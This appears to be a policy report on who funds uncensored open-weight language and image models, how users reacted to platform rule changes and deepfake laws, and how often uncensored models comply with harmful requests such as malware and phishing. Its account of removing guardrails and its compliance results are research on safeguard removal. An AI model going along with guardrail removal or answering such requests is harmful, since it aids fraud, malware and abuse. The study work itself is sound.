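Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services. About 37% sold subscriptions, 35% sold credits that customers spend on each request, and the rest were free. One of the subscription services, an erotic role-play site called Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. If all 14,000 had taken the cheapest plan, the site would have earned about $280,000 a month.

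But active users aren't necessarily subscribers. On the site's chat server, Lin and colleagues found only 183 accounts that had mentioned paying since September 2023, and that many subscriptions to the cheapest plan would bring in less than $3,700 a month. The researchers treat 183 as a minimum, which is reasonable because few people would announce that they pay for erotic role-play. But some of the 183 may have cancelled. Muah.AI's real income could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

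Muah.AI ran partly on two models from Eric Hartford's Dolphin family. It had renamed them, so customers could not easily learn who made them. The more expensive plans added OpenAI's GPT-4 and other large companies' models. Some of what those subscribers paid therefore presumably went to OpenAI, even though its refusals are supposed to have driven them away.

About a quarter of the uncensored models behind the 52 services had licences that forbid commercial use, and 25 of the services were breaking such a licence. Few of them were probably sending the models' makers voluntary payments.

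The largest revenue figure comes from a press release by Chai AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. The headline gave annual recurring revenue of $100 million (current subscription income scaled up to a year). Much of the chat on the app may be innocent, but the company has also paid outside model makers directly. Chai Research's *Chai Prize* announced a $1 million competition in which developers could submit models based on Llama. The company tested the models on its users and gave cash to the makers of the best-ranked ones. Early on, Chai told developers that it had paid out over $10,000.

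The prize is good evidence that money from a chat app can reach independent developers, though it rewarded better chat models rather than general tools. Chai also spends on its own technology. CHAI's *Strategic Round II* describes hundreds of models trained in-house and software that runs them almost ten times as well as vLLM, a widely used free program. It credits two much larger models, added in December 2025, with raising revenue by 25%. If Chai keeps its software for running models to itself, its subscribers have paid for a tool that benefits nobody else.

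### The Venice commission

Venice is the clearest case of a company paying for an uncensored model. Cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees and Jesse Proudman, who had sold a cloud company to IBM, founded it in 2024 as a private and less restricted alternative to ChatGPT. According to 10a Labs, Venice commissioned Hartford to make an uncensored version of Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion weights. Venice reports that the model refused only 2.2% of test requests.

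In text reproduced on FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*, Hartford's team, dphn, instead calls the model "a collaborative project". Both descriptions could be accurate, but collaborators don't always pay each other, and 10a Labs doesn't say what Venice paid.

Venice wanted a model for its own customers, but the team published the weights, so anyone could use it. Volunteers, including some who also repackage hobbyists' models, repackaged it 73 times in formats suited to different computers. On GitHub, 77 projects used either the model or Venice's paid service, including chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals.

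Venice sells the general version for $0.20 per million input tokens and a role-play version for $0.50. dphn's *Venice Role Play Uncensored* explains that the team made the role-play version by training the general one further, on eight Nvidia B200 processors supplied by an outside firm, Targon. The two versions are the same size, so they should cost about the same to run. The higher price may mean that role-players are willing to pay more, or that Venice is spreading the cost of the extra training over fewer customers.

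That cost was probably small. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median rental price of the newest processors at $5.45 an hour in November 2026. dphn doesn't say how long the training took, but if it took a week, eight processors would cost about $7,300 at that price. B200s may cost more, because the median includes some cheaper cards. The extra $0.30 per million tokens would repay $7,300 after about 24 billion input tokens. Venice processes 1.3 trillion tokens a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026), so the role-play version could repay its training with less than 2% of one month's traffic.

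Venice's revenue was running at over $70 million a year by July 2026, according to The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026). The $65 million round was Venice's first outside investment and came a year after the commissioned model's release, so it didn't fund the commission. Venice plans to spend the money on a data centre, staff, acquisitions and finding more customers.

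Very little of the $70 million can come from selling role-play by the token. If Venice sold all 1.3 trillion monthly tokens at the role-play version's input price, it would earn $7.8 million a year. Output tokens usually cost more, but a long story uses far fewer of them than input tokens. Most of the income must come from more expensive models and from subscriptions, which cost $18 a month or $149 a year according to the cryptocurrency news site Bankless. Venice also resells closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic and advertises privacy for people with medical or legal questions, so many of its subscribers may never ask for anything that ChatGPT would refuse.

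Venice also offers a Chinese model whose guardrails somebody removed with Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's free program. The program evidently has commercial value, but Weidmann may have earned nothing from the sale.

### Selling by the token

Companies that didn't help make Hartford's model can also sell access to it. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) lists the model, hosted by one company, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens. Featherless' *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition* (2026) offers a copy uploaded by a different account, at $0.867 for input and $1.61 for output, and names that account as the developer. The copy's licence allows commercial use, so Featherless doesn't have to pay Hartford.

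Role-players probably spend a lot on tokens altogether. OpenRouter handled about 7.2 trillion role-play tokens a week in September 2026. At $0.20 per million, those tokens would cost $1.4 million a week, or about $75 million a year. If 15.4% of the tokens were for adult role-play, as in the 2025 study, they would account for about $11.5 million of the yearly total. These figures are rough because $0.20 is only a guess at the average price.

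Most of this money pays for running models. SillyTavern's developers get none of it, because they give the program away and its users pay the hosting company.

### Investors and grants

Ghosh and colleagues report that Civitai has raised over $5 million in venture capital, some of it from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). That is roughly 180 times what the site's users paid model makers through the bounties the study covered. The hub that investors funded serves people who want landscapes as well as people who want pornography.

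a16z has also given money directly to toolmakers. Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023), in *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, announced grants for which the firm would receive no shares in return. They listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the kinds of work they admired. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 339*, lists the eight projects in the first round. One was fine-tuning uncensored models, another was quantizing models to run on home computers, and a third was a web interface for using them.

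The uncensored project was Hartford's Dolphin. In 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, Hartford said that a16z, a venture capital firm, paid for all the computing needed to finish Dolphin and had no control over the project. a16z didn't disclose the amount. Because so many uncensored applications use Dolphin models, this may be the most consequential payment yet for an uncensored language model. It came about two years before Venice released the model it had commissioned.

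Clark interprets the grants as a move in a "culture war" over whether AI should be open. a16z also has a financial interest, since it has invested in Civitai and OpenRouter, which both benefit from a good supply of open models. Hartford wanted models that would write erotic role-play, among other things, so restricted uses may have influenced what a16z paid for, but the money didn't come from people who wanted erotica.

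Later rounds were more general. *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) describes a second round mainly for language-model tools and visual AI. Its recipients included the developer of Axolotl, according to Best of AI's *Announcing our latest open source AI grants*. Lin and colleagues name Axolotl among the programs that help people fine-tune uncensored models more cheaply. In this case, a grant for general AI development helped people make uncensored models, the reverse of the spillover in link 4.

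*Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) describes none of the eight projects in the third grant round as specifically for uncensored models. The projects included tests of AI's programming and reasoning, software for training image models on home computers, and Open WebUI, a chat program for people who host their own models. The grant closest to guardrail removal went to a researcher called Pliny for work on the boundaries of AI systems.

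Other funders have paid for some of the models and tools that role-players depend on. AI Grant offers between $5,000 and $50,000 in cash or computing, according to its *grants for open source projects*. Recipients include a developer of the GGUF format for compressed models and the developer of a program that connects llama.cpp to other software. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, asked specifically for small models that run locally and chose 14 projects to receive up to $100,000 each, according to Tech Brew's *Mozilla’s new accelerator aims to support small, open-source AI* (2024).

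Meta's *Fostering Innovation and Economic Opportunity* (2025) announced over $1.5 million in grants to ten international recipients who build on open AI, with projects such as advice for farmers and robots for pharmacies. The grants give Meta a reason to keep publishing Llama, but they don't pay anyone to make it easier to run at home.

### A budget for one role-play model

Hobbyists may not need a grant. The cost of training depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so the number of processor-hours is

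H = 6ND / 3,600s

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and s is the number of operations the processor manages per second.

Suppose a hobbyist wants to make a 24-billion-weight model better at role-play and trains an adapter, as most people in this position do. Of the 562 uncensored models in Lin and colleagues' study whose makers disclosed the training method, 523 used adapters or similar shortcuts, and the makers of the other 39 trained every weight. The hobbyist goes through 100 million tokens of dialogue twice, so D is 200 million. If a rented H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors, performs 200 trillion operations per second, training takes 40 hours. The rule somewhat overstates the computation an adapter needs.

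*H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), written for the rental company Akash, gives a median price of about $3.39 an hour for an H100. The first run is unlikely to be the best, so the budget allows for four more. For data, the hobbyist has an existing model write 200 million tokens of dialogue and keeps the better half. At the general Venice model's prices, the dialogue costs $180, and a billion tokens of input, for character descriptions and earlier parts of the stories, costs $200. The hobbyist also rents another H100 for a month so that people can try the model online.

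| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 40 hours × $3.39 | $136 |
| Four failed or trial runs | 160 hours × $3.39 | $542 |
| Dialogue data | $180 + $200 | $380 |
| Online demonstration for 30 days | 720 hours × $3.39 | $2,441 |
| Total | | $3,499 |

Running the model for a month costs more than twice as much as making it. A hobbyist who only uploads the weights to a hub avoids that expense and spends $1,058. At Narahari's range of rental prices, $2 to $12 an hour, the five training runs would cost from $400 to $2,400. The budget leaves out the hobbyist's time. A hundred hours at $50 an hour would add $5,000, more than everything in the table combined.

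Fifty supporters giving $5 a month would repay the $1,058 cost of making the model in a little over four months. Keeping the demonstration online would take nearly 490 supporters at the same rate. The hobbyist could also sell tokens. The 100-turn story described earlier uses about 1.6 million input tokens, which would cost a customer $0.80 at Venice's price for its role-play version. The hobbyist would have to sell about 1,300 such stories to recover the $1,058, and another 100 a day to pay for the rented processor. Any company could download the weights and offer the same model for less.

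This is a poor way to make money, but it is affordable as a hobby. Many people spend $1,000 on a camera without expecting to earn it back, and a role-player who badly wants a better model can likewise pay for one without having customers. Link 3 is therefore more plausible as a claim about motive than as a claim about money.

### The cost of the base model

The hobbyist's $1,058 buys so much only because somebody else trained the base model. The same formula gives a rough idea of what that cost. Suppose that a company trains a 24-billion-weight model on 8 trillion tokens, and that its engineers get 400 trillion operations per second out of each H100. Training then takes 800,000 processor-hours. At $3.39 an hour, that is about $2.7 million, or 20,000 times the cost of the hobbyist's final run, before paying for staff, data or failed attempts. (A company that rents thousands of processors at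 once would probably pay less per hour.)

At $1,058 each, the 3,471 original uncensored models that 10a Labs counted would have cost $3.7 million in total, not much more than training one mid-sized base model. The true total is probably lower, since many makers now remove guardrails without any training.

Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek paid for most of the base models in this ecosystem, with money from investors or other businesses. Governments may also contribute. A 2026 headline on Fortune's *VC funding* page describes DeepSeek and China's AI boom as "increasingly powered by state money", though it is unclear from the headline how much of that money paid for training.

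Role-players may now be helping DeepSeek recover some of its costs. DeepSeek's own releases accounted for 47% of role-play use on OpenRouter in September 2026, which would be worth about $35 million a year at $0.20 per million tokens. DeepSeek doesn't receive all of that, because other companies also host its models. If adult role-play made up the same 15.4% as before, it would account for about $5 million. That could make DeepSeek slightly more willing to publish its next model, but the money arrives only after a model is finished, and DeepSeek would still have its coding and business customers without the role-players.

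### Other reasons to build and pay

Even dphn doesn't rely mainly on restricted uses to sell its models. It gives businesses four reasons to avoid closed models: their makers control the basic instructions, withdraw old versions, impose the same guardrails on everyone, and can see customers' queries. Only the third concerns refusals, and the others could persuade a law firm or software company with no interest in adult fiction.

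Coding and other agentic work now bring in much more money than role-play. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices rose 40% as demand grew for Anthropic's models and coding tool, and for open models such as GLM and Kimi. Sarı found that the median price of the newest processors more than doubled between October 2024 and November 2026. Customers for coding and agentic work give companies good reason to improve open models, but their demand also makes the hobby more expensive for role-players. A 40% rise to $3.39 an hour would have added nearly $200 to the cost of the five training runs in the table.

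Much of the unpaid work, including the largest repackager's, is a hobby or a way to build a reputation. Gryphe and Weidmann also gave their work away, and both became well known for it.

This rival account is convincing for base models, compression formats and general training programs, all of which had other funders. It is less convincing for models tuned for fiction, because Venice and Chai would have had little reason to fund them without their customers. Venice paid for a role-play version to sell to role-players, and Chai offered prizes because better conversation would keep people using its app.

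Demand for restricted uses may also have mattered more before the other funding arrived. NovelAI's subscribers were paying for the fine-tuning of open models two years before a16z's first grants, when few other consumers were doing so. However, little of what they paid for became a shared tool.

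## What happened when rules were tightened or loosened

If refusals send people to open-weight models, use of those models should rise when a closed service tightens its rules and fall when one loosens them. Services have changed their rules often enough since 2022 to allow a rough check. In an earlier case, many AI Dungeon players seem to have moved to NovelAI, another closed service, after AI Dungeon added a filter in 2021. Several later changes affected far more people, but few researchers measured the results, and other things usually changed in the same weeks.

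### Replika removes erotic role-play

In early February 2023, the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, reported that the app had 2 million users, including 250,000 paying subscribers. At $69.99 a year, those subscriptions were worth up to $17.5 million, and they included the option of making the chatbot a romantic partner, so the company was risking a good part of its income.

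Replika restricted sexual chat just after Italy's data protection agency banned the app over minors' access to sexual content. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said that neither the ban nor investors had prompted the change. The company's former head of AI said it had embraced sexual chat to sell subscriptions, which Kuyda disputed.

Users protested on Reddit and Facebook, and on 24 March Kuyda gave everyone who had joined before February the option of switching back. A day later a "low single-digit percent" of them had done so, according to the Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023). That percentage may understate demand, because the people eligible included free users and probably many who had stopped opening the app. If all 2 million users were eligible, 3% would be 60,000 people, about a quarter of the number who paid.

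Nobody counted how many users left for open models in the meantime. They had few alternatives, since Pygmalion's models were two months old, Meta released LLaMA only in late February, and llama.cpp appeared in March. Replika users were also attached to a particular character, which they couldn't take with them. One man Tong interviewed kept his account, took up role-play with a woman he had met on a forum for upset users, and switched his chatbot back within hours of hearing that he could.

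Other people keep making advances to a chatbot that turns them down. The company behind Kuki, a chatbot designed to deflect advances, told Tong that a quarter of its more than one billion messages were sexual or romantic.

Later evidence also suggests that few companion users move to open models. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 36.7% used ChatGPT and 1.3% used local or open-source models. Only 2.9% had switched platforms. The platform shares add up to about 51%, so the researchers apparently couldn't tell what many people used. Among those whose platform was identified, only about 2.5% used open models. People who had moved to local models may have been posting in other forums, which this study didn't cover.

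Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, analysed 3,383 Reddit posts by people who described romantic relationships with AI. Between 2017 and 2025 the discussion shifted from happy relationships towards platforms' rules, technical problems and effects on people's lives. Rules evidently came to matter more to these users, but people who complain about a service are often still using it.

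A small share could still be a lot of people. Chang and colleagues cite survey evidence that as many as 19% of American adults, or about 50 million people, have used AI for romance or sex. If 1.3% of them used open models, that would be 650,000 people, more than enough to supply some toolmakers.

### Stable Diffusion 2 filters out nudity

Stability AI released the first versions of Stable Diffusion between August and October 2022, after training them on web images that included pornography. For version 2.0, released in November, the company filtered adult images out of the training data. Anyone who wanted the new model to generate nudes would first have to train it to do so.

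*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts the models on Civitai that hobbyists had derived from each generation. It gives the number tagged as not safe for work and the ratio of those to other models, so readers can estimate how many other models there were.

| Generation | Not safe for work | Ratio to other models | Other models (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
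| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Most of the drop to 186 came from people abandoning version 2 altogether, though Kamachee and colleagues take it as evidence that filtering works. Hobbyists also made about 80 times fewer ordinary models from version 2 than from version 1. If version 2 had kept version 1's ratio of adult to ordinary models, it would still have had only about 460 adult models.

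The adult-image makers may have kept everyone else on version 1. If they stayed and kept publishing adapters, guides and merges for it, a person who wanted landscapes had good reason to stay too. That would strongly support link 4, since it would mean demand for adult images decided which model got the best shared tools.

Version 2 may also have been worse in other ways. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who complained about its pictures of celebrities and imitations of artists as well as its nudes. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) notes that Stability AI had replaced the part of the model that interprets written descriptions, which could explain the first two complaints.

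Stability AI soon reversed part of the change by training 2.0 further with a much looser filter, which produced version 2.1. The 2.x row in the table covers both versions, so loosening the filter didn't bring people back. Either the loss of nudity wasn't their main objection or they had already settled on version 1. The filtering was also imperfect. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found that version 2.1 made fewer sexual images when asked for them outright, but still produced some from words associated with art.

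SDXL followed in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI had gone back to training on adult images, but the company hasn't disclosed what it used. The adult models in the table are weak evidence for this, because hobbyists can add what a base model lacks. Pony's developer did so by retraining SDXL on millions of pictures.

This case provides little evidence about link 2, because every version was open. People who disliked the new model kept using the old one, which Stability AI could not withdraw. The case does show that filtering can greatly reduce a model's adoption when people already have a less filtered alternative on their computers. A filtered model may still be widely used if it is better than the alternatives. Alibaba reported filtering the training data for its video model Wan 2.1, yet Wan models accounted for 62% of the adult search results in Kamachee and colleagues'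 comparison of open video models on Civitai and an archive of the site.

### Civitai's bans and the copies

Civitai introduced stricter content requirements on 23 April 2025 and banned models of real people in May. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the ban to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that Civitai still lost mainstream card processing and turned to cryptocurrency.

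The day after the April change, somebody added a large batch of Civitai's models to an archive site that publishes no content policy. The percentages that Wang and colleagues report imply that at least 580 of them were models for restricted uses. The researchers call this a migration, but all of the archive's entries are copies or links to files elsewhere, and model makers hardly changed their behaviour. They published 451 new restricted-use models on Civitai in April and 446 in May. (Models that Civitai deleted before the researchers collected their data would be missing from both figures.)

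The May ban removed much more. On 27 May, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt added a note to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) saying that Civitai would take down all of the nearly 35,000 models they had studied. Users organised to save the models and re-uploaded over 5,000 to Hugging Face, whose rules prohibit sexual content made without consent. Kamachee and colleagues report that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

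Five thousand is about 15% of 35,000. If there were no other public copies, the ban made most of these models much harder to find, which is a better result than the stories about re-uploading suggest. But Wang and colleagues found some other copies in the archive, where people could still reach 997 restricted-use models of all kinds that Civitai had removed. People may also have private copies, and according to Hawkins and colleagues, a new model of a real person can take as little as 15 minutes to make on a home computer. Nobody has measured the most important outcome, which is how many people went on making such images.

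The archive depends on few people. Wang and colleagues traced its backup files to 942 Hugging Face repositories uploaded by 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had no description, and Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report problems. A host that searched for these files itself could probably remove many of them quickly, though volunteers could upload them again.

The account that was Hugging Face's second-largest repackager of uncensored language models is also gone from the site. 10a Labs writes that copies of the account's models persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many, or whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. If the owner did, the removal wasn't a rule change. Either way, the copies would be easy to replace, because the account had only compressed other people's models and anyone who has the originals can compress them again.

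In all these cases, people moved files from one host of open models to another. None of the evidence shows that the bans led more people to start using open models.

### A deepfake law and the end of MrDeepfakes

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, shut down a week later after a service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on 4chan and two other sites, which they don't name.

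They estimated how active each site's deepfake section would otherwise have been by blending the site's other pornographic sections into a synthetic control, the method researchers also used for the American age-check laws. On one unnamed site, the deepfake section had 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than estimated. 4chan's board for adult requests had about 3,300 more posts a week than estimated. In a sample of 1,000 threads from that board, 86% began with a request for a fabricated sexual image of someone.

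Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that people moved to other sites instead of stopping. Some surely did, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. The rise on the first site alone was more than five times that. In the 23 weeks after the law passed, that site also gained more newly active contributors (about 2,560, some perhaps counted twice) than MrDeepfakes had in its entire history (1,880).

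Better AI tools probably explain the rest. If they made deepfakes easier to produce in 2025, the deepfake sections would have grown faster than ordinary pornography even without the law, and the difference would appear in the synthetic control estimate as an effect of the law. The timing fits this explanation fairly well, since activity on the first site began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users were anticipating the law or reacting to a British deadline that month. The 4chan results are harder to interpret because the site was offline for 11 days in April.

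On the second unnamed site, posts tagged "AI-generated" increased by about 103 a week, but those tagged "Fakes" stayed close to the estimate, and those tagged "Celebrities" fell below it, though not by a statistically significant amount. Users may simply have changed which tags they chose.

The study shows that the law and the shutdown didn't visibly reduce activity on these sites. It can't show whether they led anyone to use an open model, because it counted posts and didn't track which tools people used.

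### Age checks in Britain

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites that carry pornography to check that visitors are adults. Civitai blocked British visitors instead of complying. The law could therefore either encourage or discourage the use of image models at home in Britain. People can run a model at home without showing identification, but British users without a VPN lost access to one of the main places to get one.

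The American age-check studies suggest that most people took easier routes, such as a VPN or a site that ignored the law. Setting up an image model takes longer and needs a decent graphics card. A good test would compare downloads of adult image models in Britain and Ireland before and after July 2025, which a model hub could do from its own logs.

### When xAI and OpenAI offered more

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went the other way in 2025 and let its Grok models produce sexual material. Its video generator, Grok Imagine, gave people who wanted adult video a closed service that needed no graphics card and no technical skill. If refusals were what kept these people on open models, many of them should have switched.

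Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit in November 2025 for mentions of Grok Imagine and the main open video models. Grok had 12.7% of the results in forums for adult AI content and about 22% in ordinary AI forums. The open models Wan and Stable Video Diffusion had larger shares in the adult forums than in the ordinary ones. So people making adult content seem to have stayed mostly with open models even when a large closed service offered adult features. The comparison is only suggestive, because it counts search results rather than users and Grok still blocked some requests. It also has no figures from before Grok added those features, so some people may have switched to Grok.

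xAI's safeguards for real people were inadequate. In late December 2025 users began editing photographs of people on a large scale to undress or sexualise them, at a peak of up to 7,751 images an hour by one estimate that Kamachee and colleagues cite. xAI restricted the feature in January 2026, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Much of this abuse came from people using a closed service with a few taps, so closing off open models would not have prevented it.

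OpenAI planned an adult mode that would offer erotica to "verified adults", as Brown (2025) reported in Reason. It could have provided a much larger test, but the company shelved it before launch.

There are no published figures on how many people returned from open models to closed ones after either company's change. OpenAI's adult mode did not launch, so there was little to return to. Even if it had launched, some people would probably have stayed with open models, because anyone who runs a model at home for privacy is unlikely to want to prove their age to OpenAI.

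### Laws aimed at tools

Most laws on sexual deepfakes deal with images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish them and makes platforms remove them on request, but it doesn't cover model weights, which aren't images. England and Wales have made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes. A 2024 European Union directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing such images where that is likely to cause serious harm.

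Britain has gone further towards regulating the tools. A government bill introduced in February 2025 proposed making it an offence to possess, make or distribute AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. That December, the government announced plans to ban nudification tools, which make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs.

It is hard to decide what a tool is for. A law that covers models "designed" for abuse can apply to an adapter whose description advertises that purpose, but probably not to a general image model that can do the same thing. Developers can also leave the description blank, as most of the people who uploaded the archive's backups did. A law that covered everything capable of abuse would include Stable Diffusion 1.5 and thousands of models that people use for lawful art.

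In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) argue that models are hard to regulate because they are both content and tools, and that sites hosting them fell between platform laws and AI laws. Their first example is GPT-4chan, a language model that a researcher trained in 2022 on over 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board. Hugging Face had no policy covering it. The company first considered keeping the model online with more warnings and fewer ways to run it, then blocked it completely.

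### Allow more or restrict the hosts

Mainstream services could permit lawful adult use so that fewer people have a reason to seek out or build uncensored models. Replika offers some evidence for this approach, because many of its users wanted the old service back and showed little interest in running their own. People in the AI-partner community who relied on ChatGPT also seem content to stay with a large service that meets enough of their needs.

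The evidence from Grok is less encouraging, since adult users kept talking mostly about open models. Permission would also come late, because the main compression and training tools already exist and other customers now pay for their development. Weidmann had a political motive for creating a program that removes guardrails, and adult mode wouldn't satisfy that motive. Permitting adult fiction might reduce the number of new role-play models, but nobody has shown that it would reduce the number of unlocked models useful to criminals.

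Allowing erotica would do nothing about people who want sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. A service that allows erotica has to block those images separately, as Grok's failure showed. Keeping the two apart is easier for text than for pictures, because a love story about two invented adults doesn't need a photograph of anyone.

The other policy, putting pressure on hosts and payment companies, has had clearer effects. Payment processors helped get tens of thousands of models of real people removed from Civitai, which the site's earlier ban on sexual depictions had not achieved. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such friction reduces harm even when determined people can get around it. That is plausible for casual users, who may not know where the archives are, but less so for the 424 accounts that supplied the archive's backups.

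Wang and colleagues want hubs to share digital fingerprints of models they have removed, so that a banned file can't reappear on another site. This should work well against exact copies. But a standard fingerprint changes if someone compresses the model or alters even one weight, so it would catch few of the repackaged language models.

Pressure from payment companies also affects lawful uses. Card companies don't have to distinguish an adapter for drawing adult cartoon characters from one that makes fake nudes of a classmate, and refusing both may be cheaper for them. If the displacement argument is right, cutting off lawful uses gives more people a reason to keep the archives running. The evidence so far doesn't show that this has happened on any scale, but hosts could avoid the risk by banning non-consensual material while allowing lawful adult work, as Civitai tried to do in May 2025.

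Developers could also leave lawful adult material in a model's training data but filter out specialised knowledge that would help with weapons, an option neither policy includes. Hobbyists who remove the guardrails would then unlock less of that knowledge. Kamachee and colleagues note that filtered abilities can return with enough further training. But a novelist has no reason to pay to restore a model's knowledge of weapons. By contrast, thousands of people had a reason to avoid a version of Stable Diffusion that couldn't draw nudes.

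## Tests of what uncensored models will do and can do

Link 5 holds only if uncensored models will answer dangerous requests and can give answers that help. Researchers have mostly tested willingness because it is easier to measure. The best tests of ability use large models as their makers released them, not hobbyists' altered versions, so the results may not apply to those versions.

### What uncensored models are willing to answer

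*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied with an average of 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. One unmodified model, an Alibaba model that DeepSeek had retrained, raised the unmodified average by complying with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%.

GPT-5 judged the replies, and its judgements matched Sokhansanj's on 99.7% of a sample of 300. The choice of requests is a bigger weakness. Nearly half concern Chinese rules, and one asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence, which wouldn't help anyone commit a serious crime. Partial answers also counted as compliance. But compliance rose from about zero to more than 75% on three requests for plainly harmful instructions, including a phishing script aimed at elderly people.

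The smallest models in the test had about 14 billion weights, although the most common size among uncensored models is about 8 billion. Smaller models may comply just as often, since compliance did not depend on size among the models tested. A 14-billion-weight model ranked sixth for compliance, ahead of many larger ones. The most compliant model was a merge, and it refused less often than one of the models merged to make it. Merging, which role-players took up eagerly, may sometimes make a model more likely to help with crime, though this is a single case.

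Lin and colleagues tested more models, 84 uncensored ones and 22 that still had their guardrails, with five requests from each of 11 categories of harm. The uncensored models answered 69.3% of the requests and the others 23.1%. (The category percentages for the models with guardrails are all multiples of 1/140, which suggests that there were 28 of them, not 22.)

The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 227 common refusal phrases. They also had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 score the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives eight of the categories, with GPT-4o's scores. The last column is an estimate based on those scores.

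| Category | Answered, with guardrails | Answered, uncensored | Harm score, uncensored | Minimum answered, uncensored (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 30% | 89% | 4.64 | 91% |
| Political campaigning | 22% | 81% | 4.61 | 90% |
| Economic harm | 21% | 80% | 4.56 | 89% |
| Fraud and deception | 25% | 79% | 4.47 | 87% |
| Physical harm | 22% | 68% | 3.77 | 69% |
| Hate, insults and violence | 19% | 53% | 4.47 | 87% |
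| Financial advice | 23% | 53% | 3.56 | 64% |
| Adult content | 15% | 40% | 3.79 | 70% |

Uncensored models answered 89% of malware requests but only 40% of adult ones, by the phrase count. The low adult figure is surprising because adult role-play is probably the specific purpose that makers of these models advertise most. Part of the gap seems to come from the phrase list, which could mistake "I'm sorry" or "I can't" for a refusal when a character says it in a love scene. The list could also mistake the disclaimers that often come with financial advice for refusals.

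The harm scores offer a way to check. Suppose that a real refusal scores 1 and an answer scores at most 5. If a share *p* of the replies are answers, the average score can't be higher than

5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p,

so *p* must be at least (average − 1)/4. For adult requests that comes to (3.79 − 1)/4, or 70%, which is far above 40%. For malware it comes to 91%, close to the phrase count. The real gap between the two categories may therefore be nearer 20 percentage points than 50. Llama 3.3's scores give almost the same estimates, though it is a less reliable judge. It agreed with Sokhansanj on only 68.3% of the replies in the sample of 300.

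The adult requests may also differ from what most role-players want. Lin and colleagues took them from a set based on uses that companies such as OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and a question about prohibited adult content may not ask for a love scene.

Even with these corrections, the results support the worry behind link 5. Uncensored models answered most requests in nearly every category, so a model that someone unlocked to write convincing villains would probably also write malware if asked. This is an inference, because the researchers didn't group their results by each maker's reason for altering the model.

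These results may not apply to models that hobbyists have only fine-tuned for role-play. Lin and colleagues chose models by how they were made, not by purpose, and none of the 20 models in Sokhansanj's test has a name that refers to role-play. Neither study reports separate results for role-play models. Casper and colleagues cite research in which even harmless fine-tuning led models to behave harmfully, so training a model on love scenes could weaken its refusals of other kinds of requests. But the model could also learn to write explicit fiction and still refuse to help with fraud.

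A fairly cheap experiment would help settle this. Researchers could send the same requests for adult fiction, fraud and malware to a base model, a version of it fine-tuned only on adult dialogue, and a fully unlocked version. If the adult-dialogue version wrote the fiction but refused the rest, many of the models that researchers count as uncensored would add little to the danger.

### Why an answer may not help

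Both studies judged replies by their text, so a piece of malware could get the top score for harmfulness even if it didn't run. Sokhansanj argues that removing guardrails doesn't require giving up capability, noting that only 3.2% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense. That shows the models weren't badly broken, but not that their fluent replies were correct.

A model may be willing to attempt a harmful task but unable to complete it. In a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, the British and American AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), gave the model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and asked it to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. It scored 32% because the test gives credit for partial progress, but it never managed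 to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

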